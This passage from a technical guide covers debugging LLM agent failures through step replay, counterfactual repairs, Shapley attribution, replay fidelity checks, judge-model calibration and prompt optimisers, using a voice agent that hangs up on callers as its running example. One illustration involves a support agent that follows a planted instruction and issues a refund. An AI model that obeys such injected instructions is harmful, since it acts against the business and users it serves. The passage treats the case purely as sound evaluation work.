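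The researchers also corrupted steps in successful runs to produce failures with a known cause. The two methods together produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, which the researchers used to train a small model to find the faulty step. The trained model is quick because it only reads logs, but its answers are again untested guesses.

Hints in the corrections could bias the labels towards the start of the run. The analysing model is told not to reveal the full solution, but a correction at step 1 can still contain a hint, which may save the run even if the agent did nothing wrong at that step. The search would then stop there, because it stops at the earliest success. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report another objection from *Who&When Pro*, that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the steps before the correction can differ from the recording.

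In *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes three small corrections for every step before the final answer. A step counts as causally responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. Unlike DoVer, the method doesn't begin with a diagnosis, nor does it stop at the earliest step whose correction works, as AgenTracer does. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks.

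The researchers ran the corrected code for only 201 of the 555 repairs, those from the programming benchmark. For the maths problems and the two web-search benchmarks, a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. So 64% of the repairs depend on a model's judgement, which replay is supposed to replace. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each search benchmark by hand. Leaving out the unclear ones, 91% and 86% were right.

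CausalFlow's repair prompt also includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the success rate of the corrections by 21 points on the harder search benchmark and by 6 on the medical one, but raised it by 6 on the programming problems. Knowing the answer may help a model find a real mistake, but it may also help it slip the answer into the correction. Canale and Soulis make that harder by allowing only one replacement action and deleting any free text from it, so the diagnosing model can't pass on a plan. Under these rules, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo on 62 failed runs. Five of the 62 runs were not repaired by any model.

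*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a replay to revise the diagnosis. A model names a suspected step, tests a patch for it, and takes it into account in its final answer if the outcome flips. On four benchmarks, this located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same diagnosing model. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the experiments included a placebo message and a repair inserted at the wrong step.

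The wrong-step control is worth copying. If a reminder to check the address fixes HOAi's call as often at step 3 as at step 1, the reminder works, but the result is only weak evidence of where the agent went wrong.

### Redrawing a step

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's method, doesn't require anyone to know the right action. It keeps every step before step *k*, has the same model choose again at step *k*, and lets the run continue. After repeating this many times, the developer has an estimate of how often the run fails from that point. The apparent effect of step *k* is

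1 − *P*(failure when the model redraws step *k*)

since the recorded run failed.

The drawback is that every later step is new as well. Suppose Shah's support agent, faced with the planted instruction, decides to issue the refund 40% of the time, and always follows through once it has decided (illustrative numbers):

| Step redrawn | Continuations that issue the refund | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
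| Looking up the order | 40% | 60 points |
| Deciding to refund | 40% | 60 points |
| Calling the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The look-up played no part in the mistake, but it seems to matter as much as the decision because redrawing it gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. This point, which is the decision in this example, is the last step at which choosing again could still save the run.

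The chosen step can depend on how many times the developer re-runs the agent. If the agent has a 3% chance of recovering whichever step it restarts from, a developer who runs 20 continuations per step will usually miss this. With a thousand per step, the developer will detect it, and the rule will then pick the final step. A developer can avoid this by ignoring effects below a minimum size.

The last chance to save a run may also come well after the original mistake. HOAi's agent got the address wrong at step 1. If it usually detects at step 2 that the address belongs to another resident, but failed to this time, the rule will pick step 2.

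Comparing re-runs from neighbouring steps shows how much each step contributes. In the refund example, the refund rate is 40% whether or not the run keeps the original look-up, so the look-up contributes nothing. The rate rises to 100% when the run also keeps the original decision, so the decision contributes 60 percentage points. This is the same as the placebo comparison, except that it uses a fresh draw instead of a correction.

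### Dividing the blame between two steps

Some failures need two mistakes, as when a fact-checking agent lets through something another agent invented. Shah tests Causal Agent Replay on a synthetic example of this kind. The run fails only if both steps go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability *q* when the model redraws it. In the recorded run both went wrong. If the model redraws both, the run fails with probability *q*², so together the two steps account for

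1 − *q*² = 0.91

which means that *q* is 0.3.

If the developer redraws one step and keeps the other mistake in place, the probability of failure drops from 1 to 0.3. Each step therefore has an effect of 0.7, and the two effects add up to 1.4, more than the true total of 0.91. The overcount is worse if redrawing the first step also redraws the second, as it does when the run continues from the first step, because the effects are then 0.91 and 0.7, which add up to 1.61.

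Measuring each step while the other varies gives the opposite error. A run fails with probability 0.3 if it keeps one of the mistakes and 0.09 if it keeps neither, so each step has an effect of only 0.21, and the two effects add up to 0.42.

Shapley values resolve this. They come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley used them to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of failure when the steps in the set *S* keep their recorded actions and the model redraws the others. With *n* steps, the share of step *i* is

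φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. In words, the developer restores the recorded actions one at a time, notes how much step *i* adds to the probability of failure, and averages this over every possible order. With two steps there are only two orders, so each step's share is

(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

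and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah's program, which estimates the values from random samples, gave 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for a third step that had no influence.

The calculation is harder for a real agent. Ten steps have 1,024 possible sets, so the program samples random orderings of the steps instead of trying every set. Some combinations of redrawn and recorded steps also make no sense. If the model redraws an order look-up and finds a different order, the recorded action "refund order 1182" no longer fits the conversation. Shah checked the estimates only on small synthetic examples with known answers. These checks show that the arithmetic works, but they don't measure how well the method finds mistakes in real runs.

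### Checking that the restored run matches the original

All these methods assume that the restored state matches the state the agent was in originally. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to show this by measuring how well an unedited restored run matches the original. By their account, the published work on DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow doesn't report such a measurement. They also argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should run the counterfactual, in which the same agent continues from the same restored state with a history that differs only in the respect the explanation names.

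They demonstrated the problem in a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random. They saved snapshots of 24 states, restored them and compared the continuations with the live run. A fixed script replaced the model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones, but the continuations diverged from the live run in 9 of 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed.

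The snapshots had left out the position in the random number stream that determined which calls would fail. When the researchers saved and restored this position too, all 24 continuations matched the live run.

Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed this. When the researchers restored five copies of each snapshot, the copies agreed in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position. A developer has to compare a restored run with the live run, or with a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps. Copies that share a random seed also have the same tool failures, so five of them provide less evidence than five independent runs.

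The final grade never differed in this experiment, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. Most debugging doesn't require an exact match. A developer who compares success rates needs tool failures to be equally likely in both arms, but the same calls don't have to fail. Missing or outdated data is more serious. In a second environment, AppWorld, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoring the database files had no effect, because the program kept using an old copy in memory. No error message appeared, and only a comparison with the expected contents revealed the problem.

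In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the recordings in their printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

Most of the difference was harmless. In 25 of the replays that failed the check, the printed output differed only in when a login token expired, and 24 of these ended with the same database state and test result as the recording. In 4 others, the printed output matched but the database contents did not.

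Even a replay that passes every check can behave differently afterwards. For a run with 20 logins, one replay produced 20 different login tokens, while the replay with resets produced the same token each time. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to add a playlist with the first one. This worked in one replay and failed in the other, though both had passed all the original checks.

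Leaving out the runs that don't replay cleanly skews the sample toward short runs. Without the resets, only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 steps passed, compared with 38 of the 47 shorter ones. A team that kept only the clean replays would lose most of its long runs, where replay is most useful.

### Side effects and cost

A replayed agent's tools still work, so if HOAi replays a call in which the agent emails a contractor, 20 continuations could send 20 emails. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses mock versions. Coding agents are easier to isolate. For example, VERSE starts each replay in a fresh container with the original version of the code and grades the result with the task's own tests.

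For other agents, the harness can return the recorded tool results, but only while the agent makes the same calls. Once HOAi corrects the address, the agent will request documents that the recording doesn't contain, so the replay needs a test copy of the database. For irreversible actions, it is often enough to stop the run when the agent requests one and count the request. HOAi can count calls to endCall this way without disconnecting anyone.

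A caller's responses are harder to reproduce than the state of a database. If a corrected agent asks a new question, the caller's next recorded sentence may not answer it. A model can play the caller, but if it is unusually patient, calls might succeed that a real caller would have abandoned. HOAi could avoid needing the caller's response by ending each re-run at the agent's next reply, if that is enough to judge success.

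Editing the conversation without restoring the agent's environment can also give misleading results. Suppose the agent has already booked a repair at the wrong address, 14 Elm Court. If HOAi corrects the address in the transcript but leaves the booking in the calendar, the agent continues from a situation that could never have arisen. Restoring the run to its state before the booking is better.

Cost depends mainly on how many steps the developer tests. Resampling each step of a 40-step run 20 times takes 800 continuations. Each covers about half the run on average, so together they cost roughly 410 times as much as the original run. DoVer tested only suspected steps, and on the web and GAIA tasks it needed about 10 continuations per failed run. Bonagiri and colleagues report $0.05 to $0.15 in API charges per successful repair, but their tasks were mostly short and a model predicted many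 of the outcomes. Ma and colleagues warn that adding checkpoints to an existing framework takes considerable engineering work.

A developer can save money by starting with the steps that a log-reading model suggests, since these are often close to the right one. The developer can also search by halves. If a 40-step run usually succeeds when the model regenerates everything from step 20, the decisive mistake probably came at step 20 or later, and if the run usually still fails, the mistake probably came earlier. Repeating this halving takes about 6 tests instead of 40. The search can lead to the wrong step if the agent recovers from one mistake and then makes another.

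### Repairs that do not identify a unique cause

A successful repair shows that changing one step was enough to save the run, but other changes might have saved it too. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could repair the same failure, and Bonagiri and colleagues often found one to three responsible steps in a run. Canale and Soulis say that their score rewards an intervention that works, even if it isn't at the earliest cause. Conversely, if a run contains two independent mistakes that are each enough to ruin it, correcting only one won't save it.

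In the Elm Court call, HOAi could also replace step 4 with the question "Just to check, is that 14 Elm Court?" The caller would correct the address and the agent could start again. This might fix as many calls as correcting step 1, where the mistake happened. Both steps count as causes, and HOAi might reasonably prefer the question because it would catch wrong addresses wherever they came from.

The correction at step 1 is limited in a different way, because it relies on hindsight. "Look up 40 Elm Court" repairs one call, but HOAi can't put it in the system prompt. The team still has to find out why the agent looked up number 14. Replay has at least narrowed the search from the whole run to the single request behind step 1. HOAi can freeze that request, check the caller's words against the recording, and test the prompt and the input the same way as for the hang-up.

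## Building an eval for a confirmed failure

Lai reports one run in which HOAi's agent, with its new rule about thank-yous, stayed on the line. A targeted eval would measure how much the rule lowers the failure rate over many calls, and HOAi could rerun it whenever the prompt or the model changes.

Some failures need a fix but no eval. Langfuse's *error-analysis* page separates obvious prompt problems, which a team fixes once, from patterns that are likely to return. If the agent can't tell callers the office hours because nobody put them in the prompt, adding them solves the problem. *AI Evals* recommends automated tests mainly for failures that persist after a prompt fix like this. The hang-ups are worth testing for even if Lai's rule works, because they depend on how a model handles an ambiguous reply, and the next model may handle it differently.

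The effort a test requires also matters. A few lines of code take almost no work, while Husain and Shankar estimate that a judge model needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. An annoying but harmless failure may justify only a code check.

Anthropic advises teams to write evals before building a feature. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this, because nobody can foresee all the ways a language model will fail. The disagreement doesn't apply to failures that have already happened. For those, Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks a great start, since early fixes tend to have large effects that a small test can detect.

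### Code check or judge model

A code check is fast and cheap, and it returns the same result every time. HOAi can use one on a fixed set of test calls because the team already knows whether the agent should hang up in each call, so the code only has to look for a request to endCall. In new production calls, nobody has recorded whether the caller still wanted something, so a person or a judge model has to decide.

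Code checks can be too literal. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive harness, its score rose to 95%.

*AI Evals* recommends pass or fail over a scale from 1 to 5 for either kind of grader. Grades on a scale are vague, people choose the middle to avoid a decision, and a change in the average takes more examples to detect. Anthropic favours partial credit for tasks with several parts, since a support agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. A middle grade isn't useful for a hang-up, but for tasks with several parts, a separate pass-or-fail check on each part gives most of the benefits of both approaches.

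### Building the test set

1. Collect calls on which the agent failed and similar calls on which it behaved correctly.
2. Write a pass rule that two people who know the product would apply in the same way. HOAi could reuse its yes-or-no definition of an early hang-up.
3. Split the calls into a development set, which the team can study while writing the fix, and a held-out set, which it leaves alone until the fix is finished. Keep all variants of one call in the same set.
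4. Check the grader against human labels.
5. Run the original and the fixed prompt on both sets, several times per call, at the production settings.
6. Keep the test and run it after every later change to the prompt, the tools or the model.

HOAi should store the conversations separately from the system prompt and tool definitions. If the eval reused the whole saved request, it would keep testing the old prompt after HOAi changed it.

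Anthropic recommends keeping a reference solution for each task, which is an output known to pass. It is just as useful to keep an output known to be bad. If a developer renames endCall, a check that searches for the old name will pass every call, and the developer can catch the fault by seeing the bad output pass.

Once the fix works, Anthropic expects this kind of test to pass nearly 100% of the time. But a team that demands a perfect score will block harmless changes, because an agent that passes each of 60 calls 99% of the time will pass all 60 in about 55% of test runs. Limiting the failure rate over repeated runs is more practical.

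### Checking a judge against human labels

Overall accuracy says little about a judge when failures are rare. In an example from OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025), a judge that always answers "pass" is 95% accurate and never finds a failure. Two rates describe a judge better:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags.
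- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good traces that the judge passes.

"Positive" here means that the failure is present. Some papers use it for a correct answer, which swaps the two rates. HOAi's final check might look like this (illustrative numbers):

| | Judge flags the call | Judge passes the call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person finds an early hang-up | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Person finds no early hang-up | 4 | 46 | 50 |

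The TPR is 45/50, or 0.90, and the TNR is 46/50, or 0.92.

These 100 calls must be ones that nobody used to write the judge's instructions. *AI Evals* suggests using 10–20% of the labelled examples as a training set, which can supply examples for the judge's prompt, 40–45% to refine the instructions, and the rest for the final check. OpenAI advises running the judge on that last part only once. This split guards against overfitting the judge's prompt, and a separate split of the test calls does the same for the agent's prompt.

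Husain and Shankar find that a judge most often disagrees with people because it has to look for too many kinds of error at once, so they recommend one judge per failure mode. Missing context is another common reason. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the best judge without the source document had a balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) of 58.7%, where guessing would give 50%, while the worst judge with the document reached 77.5%. But more context doesn't always help. When the researchers also removed the question, judges without the document improved from 64.5% to 79.0%, although the researchers had predicted a drop. A team can test each piece of context by ablation, as it would test a clause in a prompt.

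Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. HOAi could send those cases to a person and report how many there were.

### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose the judge flags 18% of 1,000 live calls. That isn't the failure rate, because the judge misses some hang-ups and flags some good calls. If *r* is the true failure rate, the share of calls that the judge flags is

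*f* = *r* × TPR + (1 − *r*) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*f* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1) = (0.18 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.82

or about 12%. In other words, about 122 of the 1,000 calls contain an early hang-up, and the judge catches 110 of them. It also flags 70 of the 878 good calls, so nearly two in five flags are false alarms.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and show how to calculate its uncertainty. If the judge has labelled *n* calls, and people have labelled *m*₁ failures and *m*₀ good calls to measure its rates, the standard error is approximately

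SE = √[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + *r*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)

The three terms under the root come from the sample of live calls, the estimate of the TNR and the estimate of the TPR. With the same rates throughout, the estimate of 12% has these intervals:

| Calls judged | Failures labelled by people | Good calls labelled by people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
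| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 4% to 21% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 50 | 4% to 20% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 300 | 8% to 17% |

Without the correction, HOAi would have reported 18%, with an interval of about 16% to 20%. That interval looks far more precise but probably misses the true rate. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which changes the interval in the top row to 0% to 19%.

Running the judge on 100 times as many calls barely reduces the uncertainty. Most of it comes from the false alarm rate, which applies to the 88% of calls that are good, so labelling more good calls helps much more. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, such as 10 good calls and 10 bad ones, and using it to decide how many more of each to label.

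The correction works badly for rare failures. If HOAi's fix reduces early hang-ups to 1% of calls, this judge will still flag about 9%, nearly all of them wrongly. If it happens to flag only 7%, the formula gives a negative failure rate. When failures are this rare, someone should read the flagged calls instead of relying on the correction.

A weak judge makes every error larger, because the formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1. The division multiplies errors by about 1.2 for HOAi's judge and by 3.3 for a judge with both rates at 0.65. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the method assumes the judge is better than random guessing.

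Using a judge to compare two systems is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's, so the shared rates were wrong for both. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

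The versions of a prompt before and after a fix also count as two systems. After Lai's change, HOAi's agent asks more follow-up questions, and the judge may grade those calls more or less accurately. HOAi should therefore label some calls from each version and report the judge's rates for both.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the failure rate in a sample that people have labelled and uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining calls to make that estimate more precise. It was the most stable of the methods Fiedler tried, and according to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that it is also more efficient than the 1978 formula. But Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the traffic. A labelled set that is half failures and half good calls differs a great deal from the traffic, so HOAi would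 need a random sample.

Before releasing a change, a team may only want to know whether the failure rate is below a chosen limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) covers tests for this that use a human-labelled set and a judge-labelled set.

### Testing for damage elsewhere

In the forum post *Help with trouble shooting End call function*, Nagy describes a voice agent that thanked callers and hung up after the greeting. Turning off its end-call function stopped this, but then calls ended only when the caller hung up. The fix would have received a perfect score on an eval that checked only for early hang-ups.

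Every fix therefore needs another eval for the opposite error. For HOAi, that means calls in which the caller has finished and the agent should say goodbye. It may be fine for the agent to ask once whether there is anything else, so the test could include the caller's "No" and fail the agent only if it still doesn't hang up. The results might look like this, with 30 calls of each kind and 10 runs per call (illustrative numbers):

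| Prompt | Hung up on a caller who hadn't finished | Kept a finished caller on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41% | 3% |
| With Lai's added rule | 2% | 27% |
| With "no more questions" defined more clearly | 5% | 4% |

Lai's rule does best on the hang-up eval alone. Looking at both columns, most teams would choose the clearer definition, although a company that considers a lost caller much worse than an awkward goodbye might not. Anthropic had the same problem with web search in Claude. Its evals included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and others that don't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evals.

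A fix can also damage behaviour that seems unrelated, so *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the full set of evals before releasing any prompt change. The overall score may not show the damage, because an edit that repairs ten calls and breaks eight raises it by two, the same as an edit that repairs two and breaks none.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted these changes while GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller models. On a legal task with 49 test questions, one rewrite repaired 8 answers and broke 9, so 17 answers changed but the score fell by only one question. In five of their nine comparisons, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change.

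Some of those answers might have changed without any edit, since outputs can vary even at temperature 0. A team can check this by running the original prompt twice and counting how many verdicts differ. It should then read the calls that the new prompt breaks consistently.

### How a targeted eval can mislead

A team that keeps editing a prompt until the test passes may be fitting the prompt to the test calls. Mitra and Mahmud found that 17 rewritten prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the examples used to choose them and 5.2 points on new ones. Accuracy on the test questions was 95.3% when they gave the optimiser those questions as feedback and 73.4% when they withheld them.

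People can overfit in the same way, only more slowly. HOAi might write a rule about "thank you", pass every test call with those words, and still hang up on callers who say "Cheers". The held-out set should include wordings that don't appear in the development set. If the team reads the held-out failures and edits the prompt again, those calls become development examples, and the team needs new held-out calls for the final check.

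A judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, it marked shared mistakes as correct.

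Adding a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a classifier that can replace a language model as judge, and found that language models also made nearly all of its confident errors. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models recognised the better of two answers 87.7% of the time on queries where they could improve an answer unaided, but 72.2% of the time on queries where they needed a user's feedback to do so.

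Husain and Shankar still think it is usually fine for the application and the judge to use the same model, because the TPR and TNR measure how well the judge agrees with people. This is reasonable as long as the labelled failures include the kinds that the judge misses. If an agent found the examples by searching the log, they will mostly be failures that models can detect, and the measured TPR will be too high. A random sample avoids this, but at a failure rate of 12%, a person would have to label over 400 calls to find 50 failures.

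The person labeling the calls can lack the same information as the judge. If speech-to-text dropped the caller's question and both read only the transcript, they may agree that the agent was right to hang up. HOAi should label at least some calls from the recordings.

Test calls also go out of date. If HOAi changes the agent's greeting, its saved calls will contain an exchange that no longer happens. *AI Evals* advises updating the examples as the product changes. If a test always passes, it advises running it less often or retiring it, starting with the tests that are expensive to run. A code check for hang-ups is cheap to run and worth keeping for the next model change. Mitra and Mahmud cite earlier work on detecting toxic text, in which updates to hosted models broke 10.9% of individual predictions. When HOAi replaces test calls, it should also run the old prompt on the new set, because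 scores from different sets aren't comparable.

Even a current, well-checked eval covers only failures someone has noticed. HOAi's agent could pass both hang-up tests while looking up the wrong address in one call out of ten. Claude Code's usual evals failed to reproduce the problems users complained about in spring 2026.

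## Using the model's explanation as a hypothesis to test

Ablation, counterfactual inputs and replay all begin with a suspected cause, and asking a model can provide one in seconds. The developer doesn't have to accept the answer. Lai's two questions, for example, produced a particular sentence to test.

### Finding contradictions in a prompt

A model can be especially helpful with a long prompt that several people have edited, because it can find conflicting instructions in the text without any insight into its own workings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1*, a guide to an older model than the one HOAi used, gives an example. An event-planning agent's system prompt contains instructions to answer in three to six sentences but also to "err on the side of completeness". It also contains instructions not to ask for clarification unless absolutely necessary, but to pause and ask questions when key details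 are missing. In testing, the agent sometimes wrote dense essays and sometimes refused to plan without more information. It also searched for venues when a user had only a simple question about a dinner for 20.

OpenAI recommends metaprompting, which means having a model analyse and edit a prompt, in two separate requests:

1. The developer pastes in the system prompt and a small batch of failures. Each failure includes the user's query, the tools the agent actually called, the final answer and the signal that marked it as bad, such as a low rating. The model names each failure mode, quotes or paraphrases the lines most likely to be causing it, and explains how. It doesn't propose a fix yet.
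2. The developer sends the prompt again with this diagnosis and asks for small edits that resolve the conflicts and preserve the good behaviour. The model returns a revised prompt of similar length and a list of changes with reasons.

The developer then re-runs the queries, looks for regressions and repeats the process. OpenAI suggests briefly telling the model which failure modes to expect but letting it find the facts itself. OpenAI also suggests sending unrelated failures in separate requests, because a model may struggle to connect many at once.

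Separating the diagnosis from the fix is sensible because a developer can test the diagnosis before changing anything. But the first request assumes that the fault lies in the system prompt, which is risky. In OpenAI's own example, one failure was that the agent described a summit in Berlin using miles and degrees Fahrenheit. OpenAI says the agent ignored unit rules, but the prompt printed in the guide has no rule about units. A model required to quote the lines responsible can only answer that there are none or cite irrelevant ones. Its answer is still a guess until someone tests it, although OpenAI presents the method as an alternative to "manually guessing which lines" caused a problem.

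### Optimisers that act on a model's diagnoses

Prompt optimisers automate this cycle of diagnosing, editing and testing. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a widely studied example, runs a prompt on a small batch of examples and shows a model the prompt, the traces, the scores and any feedback, such as compiler errors. The model attributes the failures to parts of the prompt and writes a new version. GEPA runs this version on the same batch and discards it unless the score rises. It then scores the versions it keeps on a larger set of examples and returns the one with the highest average score.

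On six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, and that of the small open-weight model Qwen3 8B from 45.2% to 54.9%. The gains depended heavily on how it chose which prompt to edit. GEPA keeps any prompt that does best on at least one example, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and picks among these at random. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, this gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the researchers used the same diagnosing step but always edited the highest-scoring prompt.

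Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, use a method closer to error analysis. They run every problem five times and have GPT-4.1 find the earliest mistake in each failed run and sort the failures into categories. They drop categories that occur in only one problem and keep the ten largest. GPT-4.1 then writes advice for each, with a wrong and a right example, and the method appends all of it to the prompt without testing the individual additions. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks:

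| Model solving the problems | Starting prompt | GEPA | Error taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.1% | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 74.2% | 75.9% | 77.5% |

The taxonomy method used about a third as many tokens as GEPA to produce its prompts. GEPA's gains here are much smaller than in its own paper, partly because the benchmarks differ and probably also because Singh and colleagues accept any answer that a strong model judges equivalent to the right one, even in a different format. Some of GEPA's largest gains came on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini from 38% to 69% there. *FAPO* (2026), which describes another optimiser, reports that rules to keep answers short raised the same model from 39% to 66% on HotpotQA's validation questions, where answers had to match exactly. So a good part of GEPA's gain may also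 come from shorter answers. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a newer test of GEPA, reports that it raised a DeepSeek model from 85.2% to 90.8% on maths problems, and that the added rules were largely about how to write the final answer.

Acting on a single diagnosis without testing the result can make an application worse. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) had a model read 20 failed and 10 successful runs and rewrite the prompt once. They did this three times per benchmark, with increasing amounts of data. On an instruction-following benchmark, the rewrites raised the score from 44% to between 51% and 54%. On HotpotQA, the original prompt scored 41%, and the rewrites scored 49%, 26% and 21%.

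### Whether the optimisers' diagnoses are right

These methods evaluate a diagnosis by the score of the prompt it leads to, which doesn't show whether the diagnosis was true. Singh and colleagues report that failures became rarer in nearly all of the largest categories after the advice was added, but any generally better prompt would reduce most kinds of failure. A stronger test would add the advice for one category at a time and check whether failures in that category decrease more than failures in the others.

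In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 improve a model's prompt using fake errors, which they made by flipping the model's answers. On three of four tasks, the resulting prompts did about as well as prompts based on real errors, and on the fourth they did slightly worse. GPT-4 also made similar criticisms whether the errors were real or fake. In a counting task, it often said that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one, even when the prompt already covered this. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 was making educated guesses from what it knew about such tasks rather than learning from the errors.

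Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tried the same idea with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and wrong answer keys. They found no significant loss of accuracy on any of three benchmarks, although their tests could reliably detect only large losses. They suggest that optimisation mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely draws on particular questions.

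The researchers also found a false diagnosis that improved accuracy. In Web of Lies puzzles, the solver has to decide who is telling the truth, and occasionally the right answer is "unknown". Claude gave that answer too often. A second copy of Claude, acting as critic, wrongly claimed that one puzzle with an "unknown" answer had a definite answer for all three characters. This claim led to a new prompt section stating that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". The researchers removed sections of the prompt and tested each alone, and found that this one had the clearest effect on accuracy. The rule is false, but it helps because "unknown" is usually wrong. When the optimiser saw the true answers, it tended to write milder and more accurate advice, which Claude often failed to follow.

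*Semantic Feature Analysis* gives similar evidence. Its method looks for features of an agent's outputs that separate successes from failures, then writes rules based on them. Adding all the rules led to scores 5.9 points higher on average than adding rules only where the features predicted success reasonably well. Most of this difference came from HotpotQA, and adding rules selectively was slightly better on one of the four benchmarks.

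Real failures seem to contain some useful information. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine ways of optimising prompts on five benchmarks. Rewriting the prompt without seeing any examples, and then testing the candidates, tied for the best average rank. Showing the model only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points against 4.5, but most of that came from one set of maths problems.

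Accurate diagnoses also matter more in some settings. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents that correctly detected, located and explained a failure were more likely to avoid it later, while those that only located it correctly were less likely to. This is a correlation, and easier failures may be easier both to explain and to avoid. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on 167 hard problems in the proof checker Lean. When Qwen3.6-27B was shown its own failed proof, it solved 40 problems with the correct error message, 26 or 27 with a message from another problem, and 18 with no message. Most of the benefit came from proofs written in outdated syntax, which the error message revealed. A second model showed no benefit. Qwen solved 45 problems when it tried again without seeing the failed proof or the message.

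General advice can therefore raise the score on a mixed set of questions regardless of the diagnosis. An accurate diagnosis is more likely to help with one specific error, such as outdated syntax. HOAi's hang-up is a specific error, so GPT-5.4's explanation could be valuable if it is correct, but a better score won't prove that it is.

### Why a working fix does not confirm the diagnosis

Suppose HOAi adds the rule that came out of Lai's conversation with the model, and hang-ups fall from 70 to 5 in 100 runs (illustrative numbers). That would be strong evidence that the rule works on this request, but little evidence that the clause GPT-5.4 blamed had caused the hang-ups, because a strict enough order not to hang up could prevent them regardless of their cause.

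The strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier the result is if the diagnosis is right than if it is wrong:

odds after the test = odds before × *P*(result if right) / *P*(result if wrong)

Suppose HOAi gives the diagnosis a 50% chance of being right. If the added rule would work 95% of the time with a right diagnosis and 90% of the time with a wrong one, its success raises that chance to 51%. Deleting the blamed clause is a much better test. If the deletion would cut hang-ups sharply 90% of the time with a right diagnosis and 10% of the time with a wrong one, a sharp cut raises the chance from 50% to 90%.

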